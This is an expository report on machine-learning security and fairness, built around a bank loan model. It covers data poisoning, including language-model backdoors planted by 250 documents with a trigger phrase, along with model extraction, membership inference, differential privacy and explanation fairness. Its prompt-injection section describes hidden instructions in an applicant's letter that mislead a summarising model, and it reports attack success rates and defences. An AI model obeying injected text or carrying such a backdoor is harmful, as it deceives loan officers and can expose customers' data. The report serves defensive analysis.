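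The attacker may not need to falsify the outcomes. If a group of borrowers gave that job title on a series of small loans and repaid them all, the bank would correctly record them as good borrowers, and its next model could learn to associate the title with repayment.

Few poisoning attacks have been documented, because outsiders can rarely influence training. Vassilev and colleagues describe three. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, causing it to misclassify that family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, as a loan model would if the bank retrained it automatically on recent loans.

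Language models are more exposed because their developers collect training text from the public web. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more clean text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

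The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. One of these experiments planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose, and made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

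Gibberish is easy to measure and not very dangerous, and the study's largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. The figure of 250 may not hold for larger models or subtler behaviour. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened one of the backdoors. Still, the study gives developers much less reason to assume that the size of their datasets protects them.

Defence starts with controlling who can alter the data. A dataset's publisher can release a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that users can check their copies for later tampering. This check doesn't detect records that were misleading from the start. Developers can filter out unusual records, but this works worst against small, stealthy attacks and can discard the records of honest people with unusual finances.

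Some methods guarantee that a limited number of poisoned records cannot change a decision. Suppose the bank splits its records into 100 separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. Each record an attacker adds can affect only one model. If 70 models vote to refuse an applicant and 30 to approve her, the attacker has to change 20 votes to reach a tie, so 19 added records cannot change the outcome. But each model learns from only 1% of the data. To withstand 250 poisoned documents in this way, a developer would need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed.

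Banks have more difficulty securing models they buy, because they control neither the data nor the training. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors in purchased models can survive both the buyer's fine-tuning and additional safety training.

### Model extraction

Model extraction means reconstructing a model, or building a working copy of it, from its outputs. The attacker only has to send inputs and see the results, which anyone can do if the bank offers instant quotes on its website. The loan formula has a starting value of 1.5 and three weights. If the website shows the exact chance of repayment, each answer gives the attacker one equation, and four well-chosen inputs are enough to determine all four numbers. If it shows only approval or refusal, each answer reveals much less, and copying the model takes many more queries.

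Attackers generally cannot recover a complex model exactly, but they may not need to. A copy that usually makes the same decisions could help a competitor, or let a fraudster practise evading detection without the bank seeing. Researchers have also recovered some details of the internal structure of commercial language models by querying them.

The bank can return less detailed outputs, limit the number of queries, and monitor for suspicious use. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around these measures. Any explanation that accompanies a decision may also give attackers useful information. The bank should therefore choose a model that it could still use safely if attackers obtained a copy.

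### Membership inference and differential privacy

Membership inference works because models often predict the examples they trained on better than new ones. An attacker who knows a person's finances and whether she repaid a loan can check how well the model predicts her outcome. In a simple version of the attack, the attacker treats an error below the average for training examples as a sign that her record was in the training data.

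Learning that someone's record was in a bank model's training data may do little harm if it reveals only that she once borrowed from the bank. It would be worse if the bank had trained the model only on customers in a debt-relief programme, because it would then reveal that she had been in financial trouble.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what a computation reveals. Mbiazi, Bhange and colleagues, in *Survey on AI Ethics*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure K provides ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by at most one record, and for any set S of possible results,

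Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

In the loan case, K is the whole training procedure, and the two datasets are the bank's records with and without one borrower. Including or leaving out her record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0, each result would be just as likely with her record as without it, and the model could reveal nothing about her record, but it also couldn't learn anything from the data.

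Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she was in the data. The definition limits how certain the model's output can make the attacker that she was:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 19.61 | About 330 million | Over 99.9999% |

The US Census Bureau used the last of these values for its 2020 release. The table shows worst cases, so it doesn't imply that attackers could identify nearly everyone in the census. Actual protection may be much better, but at this value the guarantee alone rules out very little. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also testing a system with attacks, for example by planting artificial records and checking whether anyone can detect them in its output.

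Random noise provides the protection. Suppose the bank publishes the number of defaults at each branch. One borrower can change a count by at most one, and a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published count is typically off by about 10, which hardly matters for a region with 10,000 defaults but makes the figure useless for a branch with 12. During training, a program can limit each record's effect on each adjustment to the model and then add noise. This usually makes the model less accurate, sometimes more so for some groups than for others. Privacy loss also adds up across releases, so two releases with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 2.

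Differential privacy protects the training records but does not stop someone from copying the model. It gives some protection against poisoning because it limits the effect of any single record, but this protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds records. One record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, and k records can change it by at most e^(kε). With 250 poisoned documents, even an ε of 0.1 allows a factor of about 72 billion.

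### Prompt injection

Suppose the bank also uses a language model to summarise applications for its loan officers. An applicant could hide text in an attached letter, telling the model to describe her finances as strong. This is prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source changes what a language model does. The injection is indirect when the attacker puts the text in something the system will read, such as a letter, an email or a web page.

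If the model can only write summaries, an attack leaves the bank with an unreliable summary, but if it is an agent that can also search customer files and send emails, the attacker may be able to obtain other people's data.

David C argues that comparing this attack to SQL injection, as security staff may do, is dangerous (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. But a language model receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's letter as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make it more likely to follow the bank's instructions, but there is no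 firm boundary between them and the letter. David C calls such a system "inherently confusable" and thinks nobody may ever fully fix the problem.

Measurements support at least the weaker claim that nobody has fixed indirect prompt injection yet. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep the user from noticing. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

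Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so the researchers treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But these rates are per attempt, and real attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks and found that attacks succeeded far more often when they could be retried and adapted to the agent's responses. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model, while adaptive attacks, with up to 64 attempts per task, succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate with fixed injections, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it on 65.23% of tasks.

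Test results also depend on the strength of the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used AI models to attack other models in 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood the strongest attacker in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries, and in 66% when it had 320. Three weaker attackers failed in every scenario within 150 queries, so a test with only those attackers would have made the model look perfectly secure. The attacks tried to trigger harmless but unrequested actions. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, so the figures describe the model alone, not a complete product.

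Kurakin and colleagues divide defences into three families: training the model to resist injected instructions, detecting and filtering those instructions out, and designing the surrounding system so that a deceived model can do little damage. Results from 2026 favour the third. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences. On one model, a classifier blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeed. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, but only Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a policy outside the model, also held up against adaptive attacks.

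In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the defense Progent reduced the average success rate of prompt-injection attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better. But the adaptive attack was of a single hand-written type, and a more persistent attacker might have got past Progent.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

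This kind of check works well for text that can be specified in advance, such as a password. It can't detect when a summary makes an applicant's finances sound better than they are. To guard against this, the bank could take income and debt from verified records, have loan officers read the original documents in doubtful cases, and make sure that no loan depends on the summary alone.

### How far software security carries over

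H2O.ai's definition of secure AI treats models much like other software, which is partly right. A loan model runs on ordinary computers, and an attacker who steals an administrator's password doesn't need an evasion attack. Four standard software security practices also work well for models.

Access control determines who can change the training records, download the model or query it. Provenance records show where data and purchased models came from and who has altered them since. Logging helps because attackers usually need several attempts. For example, David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, which may be early signs of an attack.

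Vulnerability disclosure lets outsiders report weaknesses before criminals use them. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its own models and shared the full set with government institutes in the UK and the US. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on an openly available model but on none of the closed ones.

The bank will find a reported flaw harder to fix in a large model than in ordinary software. Programmers can often trace an ordinary software flaw to a few lines of code, change them, and confirm that the flaw has gone. A large model's behaviour comes from many numbers acting together, so there is no single faulty line to correct. The developer can train the model on the reported attack, but the attacker may only need to rephrase it. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in *BrowseSafe++* suggests that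 blocking known wording helps little. The two-line loan formula is easier to repair, because staff can find and change a weight that causes trouble.

Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights for hidden flaws, as they often can with open-source code. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but widely used machine-learning methods have no comparable proof. The bank can therefore test its model against many attacks without knowing whether it would withstand a different one.

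This makes least privilege, another principle of ordinary security, more important for language models than for most software. David C passes on a rule that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. The bank's summariser could then read an applicant's letter, but it couldn't open other customers' files while doing so. Some tasks need both kinds of access at once. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for these tasks if the bank can't tolerate the remaining risk.

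## Whether explanations and interpretable models make decisions fairer

Suppose a bank lends to every applicant who lives in the north of a city and to nobody else. The model is one line long, anyone can read it, and it doesn't use group membership. But 800 of the 1,000 applicants in group A live in the north, compared with 300 of the 1,000 in group B. The bank therefore approves 80% of group A and 30% of group B.

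Post-hoc explanations of this model would be accurate but would not reveal the gap in approval rates between the two groups. The bank approves 1,100 of its 2,000 applicants, or 55%. For an applicant in the south, SHAP would give her address an attribution of −0.55, which is her prediction of 0 minus the average of 0.55. The counterfactual explanation would be that she would have got the loan if she lived in the north. If 550 people in each group lived in the north instead, the average and these explanations would stay the same, but the two groups would have equal approval rates. An explanation describes how the model gets from an input to a decision. The gap also depends on how many people in each group have that input, so measuring it requires counting them.

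### What explanations add to a fairness audit

Counting shows that there is a gap but doesn't show what causes it. In the one-line model, only the address can cause it, and an auditor who knows the city would recognise the address as a proxy, an input that stands in for group membership. She could then ask whether people in the north repay more often, and whether the bank could use something closer to ability to repay, such as income.

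US lenders already check both the inputs to their models and the outcomes. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about these checks. Lenders usually start with the inputs. Reviewers ask whether each has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and measure how strongly it correlates with a protected characteristic such as race. Some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs and bar modellers from using the red ones. For the models with the greatest effect on consumers, lenders also compare outcomes by group, using approval ratios and similar statistics.

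Explanations help mainly with the first check. If the bank uses several hundred trees, reviewers can use SHAP to pick out inputs that may deserve a closer look. With a readable model, they can see every input's effect directly. But reviewers who check inputs one at a time can miss a proxy that consists of several inputs. For example, car ownership and living in the city centre might each be equally common in both groups, so neither would look suspicious alone, even if most car owners in the centre belong to group A.

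The outcome check can also miss unfairness. At one institution in the interviews, staff compare the model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's past default rates, and treat the model as low-risk if it doesn't widen the gap. A model that repeats the effects of past mistreatment would pass this test. For example, if earlier lenders charged one group higher interest, more of its members would have defaulted for that reason.

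A clear explanation can also make a decision seem fairer than it is. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes research in which students rated simplified decision-tree explanations as fairer than explanations of complex models, even when the decisions were equally biased. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* that someone can also deliberately make an unfair model's explanations look fair. Satisfied applicants or a reassuring list of reasons therefore can't replace a bank's table of outcomes.

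### When explanations work better for one group

Explanations can also make decisions less fair. Suppose a loan officer uses them to catch the model's mistakes. If the explanations for men show that the model relied on something irrelevant, but those for women omit this, she will correct more of the wrong refusals for men than for women. The final decisions would then be unequal even if the model had equal error rates for men and women.

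Dai and colleagues tested six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on a logistic regression and a small neural network. The three datasets were German credit records, student grades and COMPAS. In their main test of fidelity, they left the five inputs that an explanation ranked highest unchanged, slightly changed all the others, and recorded how far the prediction moved. A large movement meant the explanation had missed something important. They also measured whether similar people got similar explanations, whether repeated runs agreed, and how many inputs each explanation listed.

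The difference between groups was statistically significant in 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%), while chance alone would produce about eight. At least one kind of gap appeared in 20 of the 36 combinations of dataset, model and method. Gaps were significant in 29.6% of the comparisons for SHAP and 11.1% of those for LIME. Each comparison used only five averages per group, so the tests could easily have missed smaller gaps.

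Gaps in fidelity were more common with the neural network, which accounted for seven of the 11 significant results on the main test. One would expect this from methods that approximate a complicated model with a simple one. But in the German credit data, the only lending records in the study, gaps were more common with the logistic regression (nine of 30 comparisons) than with the neural network (three of 24). So a readable model does not guarantee equally good post-hoc explanations, but it does let the bank avoid the problem by giving applicants the formula's own terms instead of an approximation.

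Some differences between groups' explanations are justified. If the model uses more inputs for one group, accurate explanations for that group will be longer, and shortening them to match would reduce their fidelity.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to text, using five fairly small language models. Some of the data were pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4% showed a significant gap between male and female sentences, and 54.8% showed one above a conventional threshold for a small effect. Training two of the models from scratch on the balanced pairs did not remove the gaps, so biased training data can't be the whole cause.

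The 72.4% figure probably overstates the problem for lending, because the model's task in the paired sentences was to identify the gender, which made gender as influential as possible. On COMPAS, where gender matters less to the prediction, the researchers found fewer gaps, but still many.

Improving a model's predictions does not necessarily fix its explanations. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compared the words that explanations highlighted with the reasons people would give. One language model classified text better than an older one, but its explanations still matched human reasons better for some groups than for others. Training the model to suppress demographic information and to align its explanations with human reasons narrowed this gap and also improved the explanations on average.

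Language models that write their own justifications raise the same issue. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports differences between demographic groups on all eight measures, with the largest in vocabulary complexity and hedging. The paper tested only whether the typical difference was above zero. That test is easy to pass, because a language model rarely writes the same text twice, even for the same person. Some pairs of explanations did differ extremely, however. If a bank used such a model for refusal letters, one applicant might get a precise reason and another a vague one, and the second would have less to act on or dispute.

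Even when explanations are equally accurate for two groups, the groups can have unequal recourse, meaning that refused applicants in one group would have to change more to get a loan than those in the other. In the two-line loan formula, every $1,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.05. Suppose refused applicants fall short of the threshold by an average of 0.25 in group A and 0.75 in group B. To qualify, the average refused applicant would have to pay off $5,000 of debt in group A and $15,000 in group B. The two groups could still have identical approval and error rates, because those rates don't depend on how far below the threshold people fall.

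The bank could check for this by finding the smallest feasible change for every refused applicant and averaging the results by group. It would still have to decide how to measure the size of a change. Measuring it in dollars may hide differences in burden, because paying off $5,000 is much harder on an income of $25,000 than on one of $100,000.

### What a simpler model can cost

A model simple enough for people to inspect can still be less fair than a more complex one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that for any simple rule of a certain kind, there is a more complex one that selects better applicants and also selects more of them from the disadvantaged group.

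In their set-up, each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features, and a true function f gives the applicant's value to the lender, here the chance of repayment. The lender ranks people by a score and approves as many as it can afford. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Two people with the same features have the same f, whatever their group.
- Group B is disadvantaged in a strict sense: the higher the f of a combination of features, the larger the number of people from group A who have it, relative to group B. In symbols, if f(x) > f(x′), then A(x) / B(x) > A(x′) / B(x′), where A(x) and B(x) are the numbers of people with features x.
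- There are no coincidental ties. Different sets of applicants have different average values of f, except that people with identical features have the same f in both groups.
- A simple rule sorts people into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a small decision tree does, and scores everyone in a cell at the cell's average f. At least one cell mixes people with different values of f.

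A small example with invented numbers satisfies the condition on groups because the ratio of A to B falls from 2.5 in the first row to 0.2 in the last.

| Features | Chance of repayment | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job and clean record | 95% | 500 | 200 |
| Steady job only | 70% | 200 | 100 |
| Clean record only | 60% | 200 | 200 |
| Neither | 30% | 100 | 500 |

The bank can afford 600 loans. To keep its rule simple, it looks only at whether applicants have a steady job. A thousand applicants do, including 300 from group B, and the bank picks 600 of the thousand at random. On average, 180 loans go to group B, and 525 of the 600 borrowers repay.

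This rule treats the 200 people in group B with both a job and a clean record as average job-holders, with an 87.5% chance of repayment, although their true chance is 95%. If the bank approves them first and then picks the other 400 borrowers from the remaining job-holders, group B gets 250 loans and about 533 borrowers repay, both improvements. The general proof similarly takes a cell that mixes different people and separates out either members of group B who are better than the cell's average or members of group A who are worse. The difficult part is showing that such a step is always possible.

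Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem shows that simplifying a model can create an incentive to use group membership. Under the true function, knowing an applicant's group does not improve the bank's predictions, because people with the same features are equally likely to repay. But once the bank ignores credit records, group membership helps predict repayment. Job-holders in group A repay 87.9% of the time and those in group B 86.7%, because more of those in group A have clean records. A bank that cares only about repayment could then gain by lending to group A first.

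| Rule | Loans to group B | Borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job only | 180 | 525 |
| Steady job, with group B's best applicants first | 250 | 533 |
| Steady job, with group A first | 0 | 527 |
| Job and record, ignoring group | 171 | 570 |

If the bank put group A first, it would gain two repaid loans, and group B would lose all 180 of its loans. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr that looks like a real case of this incentive. After some US localities stopped employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, racial gaps in callbacks grew, perhaps because employers without that information relied more on race.

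In the last row of the table, the full model, which uses both features and ignores group, is much better than the simple rule at picking people who repay, but it gives group B slightly fewer loans. The theorem guarantees only that some complex rule is better on both counts, so a bank should not conclude that the most accurate rule is, or that complexity helps in general. In this example, the rule that is better on both counts gives priority by group, which a US lender may not do if the groups are defined by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow such rules in their analysis partly because institutions often lawfully take some disadvantages into account, such as coming from a poor area.

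Among readable models, the theorem also covers only small trees, rule lists and models that leave inputs out. The two-line loan formula and the Explainable Boosting Machine can use every available input and give each combination its own score, so they don't have to pool applicants in the way the proof requires. The theorem compares rules that use the true f, which no bank knows. With limited records, a very fine division of applicants may mostly reflect noise.

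Still, the result is a strong objection to the idea that removing inputs safely makes a model both simpler and fairer. Removing an input does the most harm to members of the disadvantaged group whose strengths it would have shown.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A bank may be able to treat group B better without using a more complex model. The models with nearly the best accuracy, called the Rashomon set, can differ considerably in how they treat the two groups, and the bank could choose the fairest of them.

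US law on disparate impact has given lenders a reason to look for fairer models. Like an employer, a lender can lose a case over a practice it needs if the other side produces a less discriminatory alternative. According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025), companies often defend a model as the most accurate available. An equally accurate but fairer model would defeat that argument. This pressure recently weakened when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate-impact liability from its lending rule, though Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found such liability in the underlying statute.

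Equally accurate models can differ so much in fairness because changing the decisions on borderline cases can shift a group's approval rate while barely affecting accuracy. Suppose a bank approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay, and 100 of the 1,000 applicants in group B have a 49% chance of repaying. On average, the bank would make 49 mistakes by refusing all 100 and 51 by approving them. Approving them would therefore raise the group's approval rate by ten percentage points and add only two mistakes.

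Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues found that a model picked at random from the Rashomon set is much less fair than the fairest one in it, so a bank that optimises only for accuracy is unlikely to get a model as fair as one it could find by searching deliberately. They also found that the set grows very quickly as the bank tolerates more error, which gives it more fair models to choose from. With a large dataset, however, a typical model in the set has almost the maximum permitted error. Their theory counts every possible assignment of decisions as a model, including many that no training program would produce, so a real search will have fewer options.

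Readable models make this search more practical, because a computer can list all the small decision trees within the tolerance. The method in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the best trees first, so a bank that runs out of time still has the best ones. The bank could then calculate the approval ratio for each tree and have its staff read the most promising few. It needs group data only to compare the finished trees, and no tree needs anyone's group as an input.

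In *The Rashomon Set Has It All* (2026), Hsu, Cao and colleagues listed the Rashomon sets of small decision trees for several high-stakes datasets and searched them for trees that were fair, stable, robust to attack or private. Across seven measures, the sets almost always contained a tree that did at least as well as leading methods designed for the measure in question.

That is encouraging for the bank, which might get a readable, accurate and fair model without any specialised training. But the study evaluated each property separately, as Hsu and colleagues explain in their later paper on Rashomon sets, so the fairest tree may not be the one that best resists attack. A bank that needs several properties at once has to check whether any single tree has them all.

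These results are consistent with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, which guarantees that something better than a simple rule exists, but not that it is much better or that a training program can find it. The experiments compare small trees with methods that people can use. There is also evidence of the drawback of simplicity that the theorem predicts. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity Within Rashomon Sets*, found models ranging from highly favourable to significantly unfavourable for a protected group, all within 1% of the best training accuracy. When they required the models to be sparse, the range narrowed, and the restriction could affect particular subgroups disproportionately. A bank would therefore do well to repeat its search with a few more leaves before concluding that no fairer tree exists.

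Even a large Rashomon set may not lead to fairer decisions. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) treats less discriminatory algorithms as one of several "promises" that may not hold in practice. If the bank's records make certain good applicants look risky, every accurate model will tend to refuse them, so choosing between the models won't help. A model that is fairer on past applicants may also be no fairer on new ones, especially if the bank picked it from thousands of models.

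Lenders' methods are often much cruder than those in the research. According to Black and colleagues, most of their interviewees mainly used drop-one, in which they remove one input, retrain the model, and see whether the gap narrows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied this kind of simplification. In the example with 600 loans, a bank that started with both features and dropped the credit record would raise group B's loans from 171 to 180, but 45 fewer borrowers would repay. The bank would probably reject this alternative as too expensive and might conclude that the gap was unavoidable. A few lenders go much further, building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

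People constantly disagree about how much accuracy it is acceptable to lose. One interviewee called the question "the source of half of my misery in life" and recalled modellers who would object to a change of one millionth in a performance score. Another found this inconsistent, because the same lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% to 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. Business executives make the final decision and can keep the original model if they accept the legal risk.

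Many lenders keep data on race and sex from the people who build models, so that nobody can use it in a lending decision. At some lenders, the builders can't see the results of fairness tests either. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. An interpretable model helps very little in that position, because the builder can see what every input does but not which groups gain or lose from it.

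### A comparison on credit data

The credit-card example by Hall and colleagues showed that a readable model can look fair on one measure and unfair on another, but it did not show whether a black box would have been fairer. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared a readable model, logistic regression, with black-box alternatives, boosted trees and a neural network. The comparison used 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a 12-month default rate of 15.2%. Alcarva had excluded sensitive attributes, so none of the figures for the logistic regression reflect their direct use.

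Accuracy here means AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random borrower who repaid as safer than a random one who defaulted. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The disparate-impact ratio is the ratio of approval rates that the four-fifths rule uses.

| Model or method | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
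| Reweighing | 1.1 points lower than before | 0.85 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The readable model, a logistic regression, was fairer than the neural network on this ratio but still fell short of the usual standards. Its ratio of 0.67 is well below four-fifths, and among people who would repay, its approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group than for the other group. Like the bank that lends only in the north of the city, the lender could have published its formula, shown truthfully that it did not include group membership, and still had a large gap between the groups.

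Training methods that target fairness made a bigger difference than the choice between these two models. Reweighing, which changes how much each past borrower counts in training, raised the ratio to 0.85. Adversarial debiasing raised it to 0.84. In this method, a second model is trained to predict people's group from the first model's output, and the first model is penalised when the prediction is correct. The debiased model, with an AUC of 0.765, was more accurate and fairer than the plain logistic regression. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem suggests that such improvements should often be possible, although a logistic regression is not a simple rule in their sense.

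Reweighing lowered the AUC only slightly, by 1.1 points, or 0.011. In 1,000 random pairs of one good and one bad borrower, the model would put about 11 more in the wrong order. However, in the summary of the results, Alcarva does not say which model this figure describes. If it was the logistic regression, its AUC would fall to about 0.723, and the lender could pass the four-fifths test with a formula that anyone can read. If it was the neural network, its AUC would be about 0.781, and the result would not show how well a reweighed formula performs. A bank that wants to keep its readable model would have to reweight its own records and measure the loss in AUC.

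## What explanations and interpretable models give to an attacker

When a bank explains why it refused an application, it releases information about its model and sometimes about the people in its records. A fraudster can use this information as easily as an honest applicant. How much it helps depends on the form of the explanation and on what the fraudster could already learn by submitting applications and seeing the decisions.

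### Copying a model from its explanations

Suppose the bank scores applicants with a linear formula that has 20 inputs. An attacker who sees only scores can recover the 20 weights and the constant term from 21 well-chosen applications. If the bank also returns the gradient, which lists how quickly the score rises with each input, one application is enough, because the gradient of a linear formula is its list of weights and the attacker can work out the constant term from the score.

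This assumes that the attacker knows the model is linear, can enter any values, and sees exact answers. Reporting a chance of repayment p instead of a score makes little difference, because the gradient of p is the list of weights multiplied by p × (1 − p). In the two-line loan formula, an applicant with a 52.5% chance would see a slope of −0.1995 for missed payments. Dividing by 0.525 × 0.475 gives the weight, −0.8.

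SHAP values can reveal almost as much as gradients, which banks are unlikely to send to customers. If the inputs are independent, the SHAP value of an input to a linear score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If two applicants' incomes differ by $10,000 and their SHAP values for income differ by 0.3, the weight on income is 0.03 per thousand dollars. An attacker who has the SHAP values for two applications that differ in every input can therefore calculate all 20 weights.

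Neural networks are harder to copy because their slopes change from place to place. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied small networks of the form

f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

where x is the list of d inputs and the sum runs over h neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights Aᵢ and outputs zero if the result is negative. The gradient stays the same until some neuron switches on or off. The attack uses this fact:

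1. Pick a random line through the space of possible inputs and search along it for a point where the gradient changes.
2. Subtract the gradient on one side of that point from the gradient on the other. Only one neuron has switched, so the difference gives that neuron's weights, except for the sign.
3. Repeat for all h neurons, then solve a set of linear equations to find the signs.

Milli and colleagues proved that this very probably recovers a network that computes exactly the same function, using on the order of h log h queries regardless of the number of inputs. Without gradients, the attacker needs at least on the order of d × h queries. The proof requires that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the other neurons' weights, so it doesn't cover networks with more neurons than inputs.

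For larger networks, the researchers trained a copy to match both the original's predictions and its gradients. On images of handwritten digits, the copy of one network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when they returned only predictions. Gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold for two bigger networks, but made very little difference in one test where the copy had a different design from the original.

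In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They argue that each attack should be compared with what the same attacker could do under the same conditions without the explanation. In one of the better-matched comparisons, gradients reduced the number of queries needed to build an 81%-accurate copy of a model from 20 million to 2.5 million, though a bank should still notice 2.5 million queries.

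### What counterfactual explanations reveal

A bank is more likely to send counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what change would have led to approval. If the change is the smallest that works, it shows where the boundary between approval and refusal lies. Suppose a small decision tree refuses people with more than $15,000 of debt. A refused applicant who owes $20,000 would learn the exact cut-off, and an attacker could find the tree's other cut-offs by submitting different applications.

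Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Khouna and colleagues that uses counterfactual explanations to recover decision trees and random forests exactly. In many settings it needs far fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier attack on trees. Otto and colleagues showed that a few targeted queries can similarly recover the exact parameters of a linear model if the counterfactuals are exact.

The bank's choice of distance measure affects how much each answer reveals. With ordinary straight-line distance, a linear model's closest counterfactual changes every input in proportion to its weight, so changes of 0.3 and 0.4 in two inputs mean that their weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. An attacker can then reproduce every approval and refusal from a single answer. The distance that Wachter and colleagues proposed adds up the scaled changes, so the closest counterfactual usually changes only one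 input. This reveals much less and makes the bank's letter easier to follow.

Attackers can also train approximate copies. In one study of US income data, a copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries, although the attacker knew only the distribution of each input and not how the inputs were related. Such copies tend to misplace the decision boundary, because the counterfactuals lie close to it while the original applications are further away. *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that corrects this by also requesting a counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gives points close to the boundary on both sides.

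Query limits help less against these attacks because a few dozen requests can look like ordinary use, and an attacker can spread them over several accounts. The bank's software may also run the model many times for a single explanation, so an attacker limited to 100 requests may receive the results of far more than 100 runs.

Withholding explanations doesn't stop an attacker who can query the model freely, because they can run LIME on it themselves. For them, the bank's explanation mainly saves work. Explanations help an attacker most when the bank otherwise reveals very little, for example when each person gets only one decision on one verified application.

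### Whose data an explanation reveals

Explanations can also help with membership inference, which means working out whether someone's record was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, were the first to study this extensively. Their simplest attack measures how much the attributions φᵢ in an explanation differ from their average φ̄:

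Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)²

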